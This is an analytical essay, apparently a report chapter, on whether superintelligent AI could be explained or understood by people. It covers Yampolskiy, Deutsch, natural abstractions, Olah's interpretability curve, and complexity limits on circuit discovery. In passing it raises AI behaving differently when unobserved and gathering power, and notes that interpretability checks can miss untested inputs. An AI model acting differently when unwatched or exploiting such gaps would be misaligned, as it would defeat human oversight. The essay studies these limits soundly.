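Some writers think a superintelligence would be beyond human comprehension even if researchers one day explain today's language models. These writers have argued that people cannot foresee what a more intelligent agent will do, that human minds have fixed limits, and that a machine may use concepts no person could learn. A separate argument, based on the size of large networks, depends on mathematics. Someone could accept one of these arguments and reject the rest, though they are easy to confuse.

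### Foreseeing a better player's moves

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge described how authors who tried to imagine the future in detail had begun to feel "an opaque wall" across it. They could not say what would happen once minds greater than their own existed. When Vinge himself tried to write about such a mind, the editor John Campbell rejected the story and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

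Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI safety, turns this difficulty into an argument about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov:

1. Anyone who could foresee all of Deep Blue's moves could play those moves, and so play at least as well as Deep Blue.
2. Deep Blue plays better than any person.
3. So no person can foresee all of Deep Blue's moves.

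The same reasoning applies to a superintelligence and nearly all intellectual work. The argument is hard to fault, but its conclusion is narrow. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that people can't predict Deep Blue's moves "without machine aid", since anyone with a second copy could run it to find out what it would play. More importantly, people can know a good deal about a player without being able to foresee its moves.

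Arbital demonstrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and a human opponent who can't tell which is best gives each a 5% chance of being played. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The human then makes the same prediction about each machine's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably a strong one that the human missed, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

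People can predict where a capable agent will end up without predicting how it will get there. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't guess the turns but is confident they will reach the airport.

This works because the visitor knows where the friend is going, and Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would choose moves to win. With a trained network, developers choose the loss or the score, but they can't yet determine what goals, if any, the network has acquired. If they are wrong about its goals, they will also mispredict the outcome. Arbital argues that people could still infer something, just as anyone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. Such inferences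 help somewhat, but knowing only that a system is gathering power is little reassurance.

People can also understand a move after seeing it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone from the 11th century who wants to cool a house. That person might think of running river water past the walls, but would not recognise the sketch as a solution. They would not know how pressure affects temperature or how electricity can drive a motor. A patient teacher could explain this to them, because people in the 11th century had much the same brains as people now.

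Yudkowsky points out that a program less capable than people overall can still surprise them by searching among options they rarely consider. And a more intelligent agent isn't always unpredictable. Nobody can surprise a good player at tic-tac-toe. *Strong uncontainability*, a related entry, notes that well-tested chemistry gives us good reason to think no agent, however clever, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions.

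The same entry raises the question of whether a superintelligence might do things that people could not understand even after seeing them done, as a chimpanzee could not understand an air conditioner. The argument from prediction can't answer this because it is only about foresight. That argument still matters for safety, since an explanation is of limited use after an irreversible action.

### Yampolskiy's two claims

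Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, does claim that some explanations would be out of reach. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, makes two claims about advanced AI:

- **Unexplainability:** for some of its decisions, no explanation can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible.
- **Incomprehensibility:** for some of its decisions, no person could completely understand any explanation that is 100% accurate.

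Unexplainability and incomprehensibility are nearly the same when the listener is human, and differ mainly in what causes the failure. He attributes unexplainability to the explanations themselves, which he thinks would fail even if the listener were another AI, and incomprehensibility to the limits of human understanding.

His main example of unexplainability is a network that decides on mortgages using 100 facts about each applicant. If the bank reports every fact and every weight, it has merely handed over a copy of the network. If it reports only the two most important facts, the explanation is inaccurate because the other 98 also counted. For example, each fact might add to or subtract from a score, with the bank lending if the total is above zero. If an applicant's income adds 30 and debts subtract 25, those two facts alone give a score of 5, enough for a loan. But if the other 98 together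 subtract 8, the total is below zero and the bank refuses.

Yampolskiy is right that the two-fact explanation would mislead the applicant. But the bank could say that the application fell just short, and that it would have succeeded if income had added 34 instead of 30. That statement would be true, even though it leaves out a great deal. Yampolskiy's standard of 100% accuracy counts omissions as errors. By that standard nobody understands the weather or the human body either, and he accepts that his result extends to science in general. His argument also applies to a mortgage program far simpler than a superintelligence, so it can't show that a superintelligence would pose a new kind of problem.

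The standard is reasonable for some purposes, however, such as proving that a model will never deceive anyone.

Yampolskiy also treats explanation as a form of file compression. An explanation must be shorter than the whole model but keep everything relevant to the decision, and mathematicians have proved that no method can shorten every possible file without losing something. Some conceivable decisions therefore have no short explanation, but a useful AI might not make many of them, and networks that generalise must be exploiting regularities of some kind. Yampolskiy anticipates the reply that an AI could stick to decisions it was able to explain, and objects that it would then sometimes have to pass over the best one. That is a real drawback, but developers could accept it, just as a hospital might prefer a slightly less effective treatment whose side effects doctors understand.

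A third argument uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that some true mathematical statements have no proof within a given system of axioms. Yampolskiy pairs decisions with mathematical statements and explanations with proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that the pairing may not preserve what the decisions are about. It also changes the question from how the machine reached a decision to whether the decision was right. A proof would show, for example, that sacrificing a queen forces checkmate in 12 moves. But a description of how the computer reached its decision can be complete even if nobody can prove that the decision was good.

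His arguments for incomprehensibility start from differences in human ability. Universities admit students to demanding courses by test score, and adults tell small children simplified stories about where babies come from. He thinks the gap between a superintelligence and the cleverest person would be at least as wide, so its explanations would have to be just as simplified. He predicts that any concept requiring an IQ above 250 would be out of reach, because nobody has ever scored that high.

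An IQ of 250 means less than it seems to, because IQ tests rank people against one another and don't measure which ideas people can learn. The tests usually have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 250 is ten standard deviations above average. If scores followed the usual bell curve exactly, about one person in 10²³ would reach it. Only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived, far too few for anyone to be expected to score that high. The tests also measure what one person can do alone in an hour or two, while scientists work with colleagues over whole careers.

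Yampolskiy's best argument concerns memory. Computer scientists sort abstract machines into classes, and a machine in a lower class can't do everything that one in a higher class can. For example, a machine with a fixed number of internal states can't always check whether the brackets in a text match, because it loses count when too many are open, but a machine that can keep an unlimited tally can. Yampolskiy thinks people would be like the simpler machine. A person can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and a machine that held a trillion would seem to have no limit. But a person with a pencil can keep a tally too, and Yampolskiy grants that with infinite time people would belong in the same class as a superintelligence. So the dispute is about how much tools and time can add to a human mind.

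### Closed minds and their tools

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts could never let it grasp that property or theory. Monkeys, he supposes, are closed to the idea of an electron. Closure is relative to the type of mind, so monkeys' inability to think about electrons doesn't make electrons any less real or natural.

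McGinn also describes a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could never conceive of atoms, which it can't see, so it could never explain effects that depend on them, such as why heat makes iron expand. It could still notice that iron expands and wonder why. He thinks people are in this position with consciousness. They can see that it depends on the brain, but they can't conceive of the property of the brain that explains it.

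McGinn was not writing about AI, and only part of his argument carries over. He gives specific reasons for thinking that neither introspection nor brain research could reveal the missing property. Anyone who uses closure to argue that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible needs comparable reasons to think people can't conceive of its methods. It isn't enough to point out that human minds must have some limits, because that doesn't establish where the limits are. McGinn himself calls a long history of failure "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", and the history of failing to explain neural networks is short.

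The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that any finite mind has a structure that restricts what it can think, so there must be thoughts that people are unable to have. If he is right, a superintelligence would have limits too, and it might be unable to think some thoughts that people can.

*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) replies that writers like McGinn confuse being unable to represent something with being unable to imagine it. A tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, shows the difference. Each corner of an ordinary cube corresponds to a list of three digits, each 0 or 1, so a cube has eight corners. A tesseract needs lists of four digits, so it has 16. An edge joins two corners whose lists differ in one digit, so four edges meet at each corner. Each edge has two ends, so there are 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges. Anyone can follow this calculation, even though probably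 nobody can picture a tesseract. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) made an earlier version of this argument against McGinn.

Boudry and colleagues also object that claims about closure usually concern one unaided brain. People can't see ultraviolet light, but they have built instruments that detect it. A community of scientists can model the climate with computers and mathematics, though no one could do it in their head. Visitors from space who studied people 40,000 years ago might have reported that a brain evolved for slow, medium-sized objects would never understand curved space-time. People now understand it, although the human brain has hardly changed since then.

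If science does have a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect progress to become gradually harder rather than stop abruptly. They put the burden of proof on the pessimists, who would have to show that no combination of tools could ever bring people closer to an answer.

That is a fair demand to make of someone who says people will never understand a superintelligence, but it does not show that they will. Boudry and colleagues accept that science might one day produce accurate theories that nobody can grasp. Their swamp is also less comforting for AI than for physics, because developers replace their models every few months, while the laws of physics stay the same. If each model takes more effort to explain than the last, people could fall further behind without reaching a limit.

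### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch goes much further than Boudry and colleagues, arguing in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that anyone can explain. The forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces the central passage, in which Deutsch replies to the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee.

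Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed and memory, they can make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. His reason is that brains and computers are universal, meaning that with enough time and storage they can carry out any computation. If people instead lack something that no amount of speed and memory could supply, he says, the argument amounts to claiming that the world is not explicable, which is no better than believing in the supernatural.

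The second half of this argument is weak, because something that only a superhuman mind could explain would still have an explanation. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, but that doesn't make atoms supernatural. McGinn had made the same point two decades earlier, when he argued that something can be natural and still be beyond our understanding.

A commenter on the forum post objects that a truly universal computer needs unlimited memory, which no person has. Someone replies that people can make more memory whenever they need it. This seems right up to a point, but the supply of paper and computers is also finite.

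Another commenter objects that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. A person with endless paper could work through an enormous calculation, such as the 3,100 years of arithmetic needed to produce one token of a language model's output by hand, and still be unable to explain the result. Einstein joked that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. The pencil stored intermediate steps, but he took the important ones back into his head to reason about them. If an explanation has so many interlocking parts that no useful portion of it fits into anyone's head, more paper won't help anyone understand it. Deutsch's defenders reply that he never equated understanding with computing, and the quoted passages do treat them separately. But if the two are separate, the fact that brains can carry out any computation doesn't prove that they can understand any explanation.

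Vinge raised a similar difficulty in 1993. He called a human-like mind that ran very fast "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought a "strongly superhuman" mind might differ from ours as ours does from the dog's. Deutsch can answer that people, unlike dogs, are universal explainers. Boudry and colleagues suggest something like this when they compare other animals to adding machines and people to programmable computers. Running an adding machine faster won't make it play chess, but a slow computer can eventually do whatever a fast one does. This settles the matter only if there is no comparable threshold above the human one, which no one has shown. Deutsch himself calls it a "guess" that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer, like a person.

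The interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast raised a different objection with Deutsch, that people vary widely in what they can explain. He said that between 21% and 24% of Americans score in the lowest band of a national literacy survey, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether those people could come up with the theory of quantum computing. This is a problem for the claim that *every* person can explain everything. It matters less for whether humanity could understand a superintelligence, because only some people would need to understand it, perhaps by dividing up the work.

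Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, an opinion column, argues against Deutsch using his own subject, quantum mechanics. The theory predicts experimental results extremely well, but most physicists admit that it makes little sense to them, and few share Deutsch's interpretation, in which everything that can happen does happen in some universe. The column predicts that science will become more baffling as it advances.

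But physicists may understand quantum mechanics better than they say they do. Boudry and colleagues report that beginners have to trust the mathematics, while experts can often tell what sort of answer to expect before they calculate it, and sense when an answer is wrong. De Regt's test of intelligibility requires roughly this ability, and physicists developed it over decades for a theory that nobody can picture.

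Deutsch has therefore not proved that people could understand a superintelligence. The record of tools and training gives his optimism some support, but it doesn't show how long reaching that understanding would take. Deutsch could be right even if people needed two centuries to learn an explanation, but that explanation would be useless to anyone who has to decide next month whether to switch a system on.

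### Alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the problem in a form that researchers can at least begin to test. Let C_M be the set of concepts a machine uses and C_H the set that people understand. If every machine concept is already a human one, an interpreter can read the machine's computation directly. Otherwise there are some concepts in

C_M \ C_H,

which means everything in the first set that is not in the second. People could learn many of these with effort and a good explanation, as students learn what entropy is. An *alien concept* is one that people could not learn at all, because nothing they understand would serve to translate it. If a model relied heavily on alien concepts, interpretability research on it would fail however good the tools were.

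Anyone who assumes that this won't happen accepts what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything that is important for a machine's behaviour, and in its weak form, that they can understand most of it. Both forms assume that people have plenty of time, memory aids and well-made explanations, and apply only to machines within some "explanatory complexity class".

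Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they don't argue for the truth of either form of the principle. They call it a conjecture, show that their field depends on at least the weak form, and ask other researchers to make it precise and then prove or refute it. They compare it to Deutsch's universality, with the idea that intelligences in the same class could all explain one another, but they don't define the class. If it includes only machines that people can explain, the principle is true by definition and we learn nothing from it about a superintelligence. The principle is as bold as Deutsch's claim, and needs as much support, if the class includes every possible machine. The weak form also covers only "most" of a machine's behaviour, which might not include the part that matters, such as what it does when nobody is checking.

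Researchers have found at least one candidate for an alien concept. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) changed small pictures of animals and vehicles very slightly, so that a trained network put each one in a different, randomly chosen class. For example, the network might classify a picture as a cat when it still looked exactly like a dog to a person. The researchers then labelled every picture with the network's answer and trained a new network on them. Many of these labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary, unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The slight changes must therefore have added faint patterns that carry real information about what cats and dogs look like, although people don't see them.

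These patterns are certainly outside C_H in the everyday sense, but they are probably not alien in the strict one. Researchers produced them on purpose, measured how useful they were, and explained in ordinary language what they do. As with the tesseract, people can represent them without being able to picture them. A network's concepts can therefore be strange to us long before it is more intelligent than we are, and we may still be able to understand them.

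### Whether different minds find the same concepts

If the world itself favours certain concepts, a superintelligence would probably use many of the same ones as people. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. His standard example is a gas. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, each with its own position and velocity, but someone across the room who wants to know whether the container will burst needs only a few numbers, such as the temperature and pressure. Collisions between molecules scramble the other details so thoroughly that they have no predictable effect at a distance. If X stands for all the details, Y for something far away and f(X) for the short summary, then

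P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | f(X)),

so knowing every molecule gives almost no better forecast of Y than knowing the summary.

Wentworth hypothesizes that most of the physical world allows short summaries like this, that human concepts such as "tree" and "temperature" are largely such summaries, and that very different minds will arrive at roughly the same ones. The last claim matters most here and is the least secure. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the work in 2023 and found gaps between the theorems Wentworth had proved and the claims he wanted them to support.

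The hypothesis also allows for a superintelligence to have concepts that humans lack. Where chaos has destroyed the details, a smarter mind gains nothing by trying to track them. But people ignore many other details, such as how thousands of genes jointly affect a disease, only because they can't keep track of them all. A mind with a much larger memory might summarize those details using concepts that have no human counterpart. Wentworth therefore gives us more reason to expect a superintelligence to have our concepts than to expect it to have only ours.

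In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues tested whether networks trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in the same way. They gave about a thousand pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, and recorded the activations. For each item, they listed the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly and made the same list for the language model. The score was the fraction of items that the two lists shared, so a picture of a lighthouse and its caption would score 0.2 if their lists had two of the ten items in common. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 on average.

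Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of vision models, even though the language models were trained on words and the vision models on pictures. Huh and colleagues think capable networks are converging on a shared model of reality. They suggest this happens because fewer representations work as the number of tasks grows, bigger networks are more likely to find one that works, and networks tend toward simple solutions. But the highest similarity score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether this meant strong similarity obscured by noise or weak similarity with most of the differences unexplained.

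Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested this result in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and found that it depends on the measure. Wider and deeper networks tend to get higher similarity scores even if they have nothing real in common, so a rising score can be a side effect of size. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions, recalculated the scores, and measured how far the real scores exceeded the shuffled ones. On measures that compare the overall shape of two representations, most of the apparent convergence disappeared. The models still placed the same items near one another, but at different distances.

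That is still evidence of something shared, which a researcher could use to translate one model's concepts into another's. It is weaker evidence about people, because two networks may agree with each other and not with us. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler et al., 2023) measured agreement with people directly. People had chosen which of three pictures did not belong, and the study checked whether image networks' representations of the pictures led to the same choice. Making the networks bigger had essentially no effect on how often they agreed with people. The training data and the training task mattered much more.

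This suggests that today's language models have familiar concepts partly because they learned from human-written text. Even the captions in the 2024 experiment record what their human writers thought worth mentioning. A system trained mostly by reinforcement learning, on problems that people can't solve, would be less influenced by human writing. We can't infer from the convergence results what concepts it would form, because nobody has measured such a system.

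### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who helped found the field of mechanistic interpretability, guessed that as models improve, they go from easy to understand to harder, then easier, then harder again. Evan Hubinger reported this guess, with a graph, in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019).

| Model | Concepts Olah expected inside it | How readable |
|---|---|---|
| Very simple | Few, and easy to follow | Very |
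| Moderately capable | Confused, because the model is too weak to form better ones | Less |
| About as good as people | Crisp, and similar to human ones | More |
| Far better than people | Increasingly alien | Less and less |

If the curve is right, today's research could leave people too pessimistic or too optimistic. Researchers might struggle with a moderately capable model and give up just before the work became easier, or they might succeed with a model at about human level and expect their methods to keep working on its successors, whose concepts would begin to diverge from human ones.

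The best test of Olah's proposed rise from confused to crisp concepts found evidence against it. In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people pictures that activated a single unit of a network strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it more. They collected more than 130,000 answers covering nine image models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, from 2014, and some of the latest were harder. The test covered only single units, so it can't rule out that the concepts became crisper in a form spread across many units.

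Evidence from language models is mixed. Cammarata found that most neurons have one main function, even in open models with trillions of parameters, which fits the idea that capable models have crisp concepts. But he has not shown that weaker models had more confused ones. In inneratom-ai's measurements, larger models generally needed more neurons per token. They therefore take longer to read, but this does not show that individual neurons are harder to understand.

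No evidence yet supports or rules out the final fall in Olah's curve for general systems. He drew that part of the graph without data. Researchers could start to collect some by repeating the picture test, or a similar one, on a series of models ranging from below human ability at one task to well above it.

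## What mathematics proves about the limits of explanation

Some mathematical arguments about the limits of explanation don't depend on how human minds or machine concepts work. The simplest is that a large network contains more numbers than anyone could read, so nobody could take in a complete account of it.

### More than anyone could read

A model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes up 16 trillion bits. People read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, a figure that Suzuki and Wang use in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026). At 4.6 characters a word and 7 bits a character, someone reading nonstop would get through about 4 billion bits a year.

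| | Bits |
|---|---|
| 70,000 memorised digits of π, a world record | 233,000 |
| One year of reading without a break | 4 billion |
| Eighty years of reading without a break | 320 billion |
| A trillion parameters | 16 trillion |

One person could read about 2% of the model's parameters in a lifetime. About 12,000 people reading eight hours a day could get through all of them in a year, but they still wouldn't know how the model works, so reading speed is not the main obstacle.

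The parameters and the code that runs them describe a model completely, so the shortest complete description can't be longer than that. It may be far shorter. Before training, a network's parameters look random, but a computer usually generates them from a single starting number, so a short program can reproduce all 16 trillion bits.

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, measures this minimum. The record holder memorised 233,000 bits of π, but a program of a few hundred characters can print the same digits. Most strings of bits have no such short program. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are more than 10 bits shorter than a string of n bits, so fewer than one string in 1,000 can be compressed by more than 10 bits. Trained parameters are not typical strings, but no general method can calculate how far they can be compressed.

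A short program may also be useless as an explanation. If a network learns a board game only by playing against itself, the training code and random seed completely describe the finished network, perhaps in a few thousand lines. To learn anything about the network from those lines, someone would have to run the training again. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it can show that every complete description is too long to read, but not that a short one would help anyone understand the network.

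### A theorem about four conditions

In May 2026 Suzuki and Wang used Kolmogorov complexity to prove that an AI system and its explanation can't meet four conditions at once:

- **A complex environment:** no short program can produce the right answers, even when it has the questions.
- **Good performance:** the system gives the right answers a high probability.
- **A short explanation:** people have time to read it. Suzuki and Wang treat this as necessary for understanding, but not sufficient.
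- **Complete faithfulness:** a fixed program can use the explanation to calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes.

Let x be a question and y its right answer. Q(y|x) is the probability the system gives to that answer, |e| is the length of the explanation in bits, and C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. Leaving out some small terms, the theorem is

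average of −log₂ Q(y|x) + average of |e| ≥ average of C(y|x).

The first term, the logarithm of a measure called perplexity, measures how unlikely the system rates the right answers. It is zero if the system gives the right answer a 100% chance, and about 10 if it gives that answer a chance of 1 in 1,000. This term plus the length of the explanation must be at least the complexity of the answers.

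The proof turns the explanation into part of a program. Suppose a system gives three possible answers probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Someone can divide a line from 0 to 1 into stretches of those lengths and label them 0, 10 and 11. An answer with probability Q needs a label of about −log₂ Q bits, so likelier answers get shorter labels. Anyone who has a completely faithful explanation can calculate the probabilities, draw the same line and turn a label back into an answer. The explanation and the label therefore make up a program that produces y from x, so together they can't be shorter than the shortest such program. The small terms account for the decoder and for marking where the explanation ends.

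For example, suppose an answer has a complexity of 1,000 bits and the system gives it a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰. The label takes 200 bits, so the explanation needs about 800 bits, or 114 characters.

### Random answers and arbitrary facts

Part of the complexity in the inequality is randomness, which doesn't require a longer explanation. A record of 1,000 fair coin tosses usually has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. The best possible forecaster gives every sequence a chance of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the surprise is also 1,000 bits, and the explanation can be as short as "all sequences are equally likely".

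Randomness adds the same amount to both sides, so it never makes a longer explanation necessary. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their inequality would imply nothing about explanations if they replaced C with the average randomness of the answers. This matters for language models because most of a good model's loss comes from text that nobody could predict. Such text accounts for about 92% of Chinchilla's loss in the corrected scaling formula.

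The inequality does restrict explanations when answers are complex but fixed. Suzuki and Wang give the example of an environment with one question, whose answer is always the same long, patternless string. A system that answers correctly must contain the whole string, and so must any complete explanation of the system. More familiar cases are a telephone directory and arbitrary facts, such as what balloons are made of.

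The theorem can't show that the explanation of a single answer must be much longer than the answer itself, which people can usually read. A program can always produce an answer by containing a copy of it, so C(y|x) is never much larger than the answer's length.

The same proof gives a stronger result if x is a long list of questions and y is the list of answers. Suppose a system has learned a million unrelated six-digit numbers, each listed under a name. Each number contains about 20 bits, so a complete explanation of the system needs about 20 million bits, which would take 43 hours to read. The explanation could still be easy to understand, since it might be just "find the name and read out the number", followed by the list of names and numbers.

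So a complete account of a knowledgeable system has to include what the system knows. This makes Yampolskiy's claim that some explanations can't be both fully accurate and comprehensible more precise, but it has the same weakness, because it applies to a directory as well as to a superintelligence. Suzuki and Wang also say that calculating the complexity of a real environment is practically impossible. They hypothesize that language is complex enough, because nobody could generate good text before large language models. That is plausible, since these models have absorbed many facts.

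The theorem does not rule out partial explanations. "It always answers with six digits" is a short and entirely accurate statement about the system that learned the directory. How long a partial explanation must be depends on the aspect of behaviour it covers, which may be much simpler than the behaviour as a whole. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining the parts that matter for an application, and want regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. Where people can accept worse performance, they could use a simpler system and explain it completely.

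### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever output something forbidden. The theorem covers any property of programs' output that some programs have and others lack. It limits how far automated checks can replace explanations of AI models.

No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print "2 + 2 = 5". For any program P, we can build a second program that runs P, discards its output, and then prints "2 + 2 = 5". The second program prints this if and only if P eventually stops, so a checker that could always predict the printing could also tell whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

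The theorem is about a single method that has to work for every program. People can still prove things about a particular program, and programmers often do. For example, a program whose only instruction is "print 0" will never print "2 + 2 = 5". Developers also don't need a method that works for every system, because they can refuse to use any system they can't check.

Language models also differ from the programs in Turing's proof because they always stop. Developers usually set a maximum output length, as Suzuki and Wang note. Input length is limited too, so someone could in principle test every possible input. In practice, this would take too long, since there are far too many possible texts of even ten tokens. An agent that could write and reread unlimited files would be closer to the programs in Turing's proof than a model on its own.

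### How hard it is to find an explanation

Computer scientists call a problem easy, or tractable, if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows such a method for any of the NP-complete problems, a large family of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. If someone found one for any NP-complete problem, it would lead to such methods for all of them.

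*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) determines how hard it is to answer questions about a single decision made by a model with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output.

| Question | Decision tree | One-layer network | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
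| Do these inputs guarantee the decision, whatever the others are? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a "yes"? | Easy | Harder still | Harder still |

"Hard" here means NP-complete or an equivalent. The problems marked "harder still" would probably remain hard even if we could solve every NP-complete problem instantly.

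Suppose a bank's network uses 100 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, and the bank wants to know whether 30 of them guarantee a refusal. The other 70 can be combined in about 10²¹ ways, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 37,000 years. With a one-layer network, the bank can instead add up the weights to see whether the other 70 facts could outweigh the 30.

Hidden layers make it hard to find what would change a network's decision, because they can imitate any logic circuit. A neuron that computes 1 − x acts as "not", turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. A neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 and replaces negative results with zero acts as "and", because it outputs 1 only if all three inputs are 1. Someone can therefore build a network that contains a difficult logic puzzle, so that finding what would change its decision requires solving the puzzle.

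The table is poor evidence that people can't understand networks, because finding the smallest guarantee is also hard for decision trees, a standard example of a model people can read. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, and they say that future work should look beyond the worst case.

### Searching for circuits

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked similar questions about circuits. They proved that it is NP-complete to find a circuit, no larger than a given size, that reproduces the network's output by itself for one input. The problem is harder still if the circuit has to work for every possible input. It is also NP-complete to find a limited set of neurons whose removal changes the output for one input.

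One proof turns the puzzle of finding four people in a crowd who all know one another into a search for a small circuit in a network. The network has a neuron for each person and one for each friendship, plus an input and an output. A friendship neuron is active only if both friends' neurons are in the circuit, and the output neuron is active only if at least six friendship neurons are. Four people who all know one another have exactly six friendships between them, so a working circuit of 12 neurons (4 + 6 + 2) exists only if four such people do. An easy method for finding small circuits would therefore solve the friendship puzzle for groups of any size.

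That network has only four layers, so keeping networks shallow does not remove the difficulty. Approximation is also limited, because under standard assumptions no easy method can guarantee a circuit with at most a fixed number of neurons more than the smallest one.

Less ambitious searches are easy. One finds neurons that respond to a given set of inputs and not to another set. Another finds a circuit that works for one input and identifies at least one neuron the circuit needs. Researchers can find such a circuit by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. But the result may contain thousands of unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues think a popular automatic method mostly finds circuits of this kind, which would explain why its results vary so much between tasks.

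Someone could build a worst-case network, but training may rarely produce one. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Guerzhoy (2024) raises a similar problem with a supposed proof that no feasible method could learn human-like intelligence from data. The proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data, and a repaired version would have to account for the kinds of solution that particular learning systems tend to find.

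Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far is against it. For example, *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes how the circuits found by a common method change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts. But the circuits could also change because a network contains several good ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits can carry out the same computation. If a network does contain several good circuits, a search is more likely to find one, but no single circuit is the only explanation.

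Practical methods also avoid the hardest version of the problem, which is finding the smallest circuit. The running time of the method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) grows roughly with the square of the number of places in the model it examines. It can be this fast because it is not guaranteed to find the smallest circuit. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 of Llama's 459,000 neurons to account for grammatical agreement, which was useful even if fewer would have been enough.

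The difference between checking a circuit on one input and on every input matters more for safety. Running the circuit is enough to check one input, but checking every input is hard in the worst case, so a circuit may pass all of a researcher's tests and fail on an input nobody tried.

### The assumptions behind the results

The results about finding explanations depend on unproven conjectures, while Suzuki and Wang's inequality and Rice's theorem do not. One conjecture that computer scientists often used in this area has turned out to be false.

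| Assumption | What depends on it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP: NP-complete problems have no easy method | The hardness of finding the smallest explanations and circuits | Open |
| FPT ≠ W[1]: some problems stay hard even when a chosen quantity is small | The hardness of finding circuits even when they are very small | Open, but with less support than before |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis: the logic puzzle 3-SAT takes exponential time | Some conclusions about checking networks | Refuted in October 2026 |

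Fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) problems are those whose solving time grows very fast only with some quantity that people may be able to keep small. One example is choosing k people from a crowd so that every friendship includes at least one of them. The number of steps is about 2ᵏ times the size of the friendship network, which is manageable if k is 10. Nobody knows a comparable method for finding k people who all know one another, or for finding small circuits. Trying every set of 12 neurons in Llama would mean checking about 10⁵⁹ sets.

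In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described the result that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation* and reported that other researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. A Claude model found the core algorithm in Anthropic's own published refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Neither result makes NP-complete problems easy. With 1,000 variables, a method that takes 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ but still too many to run in practice.

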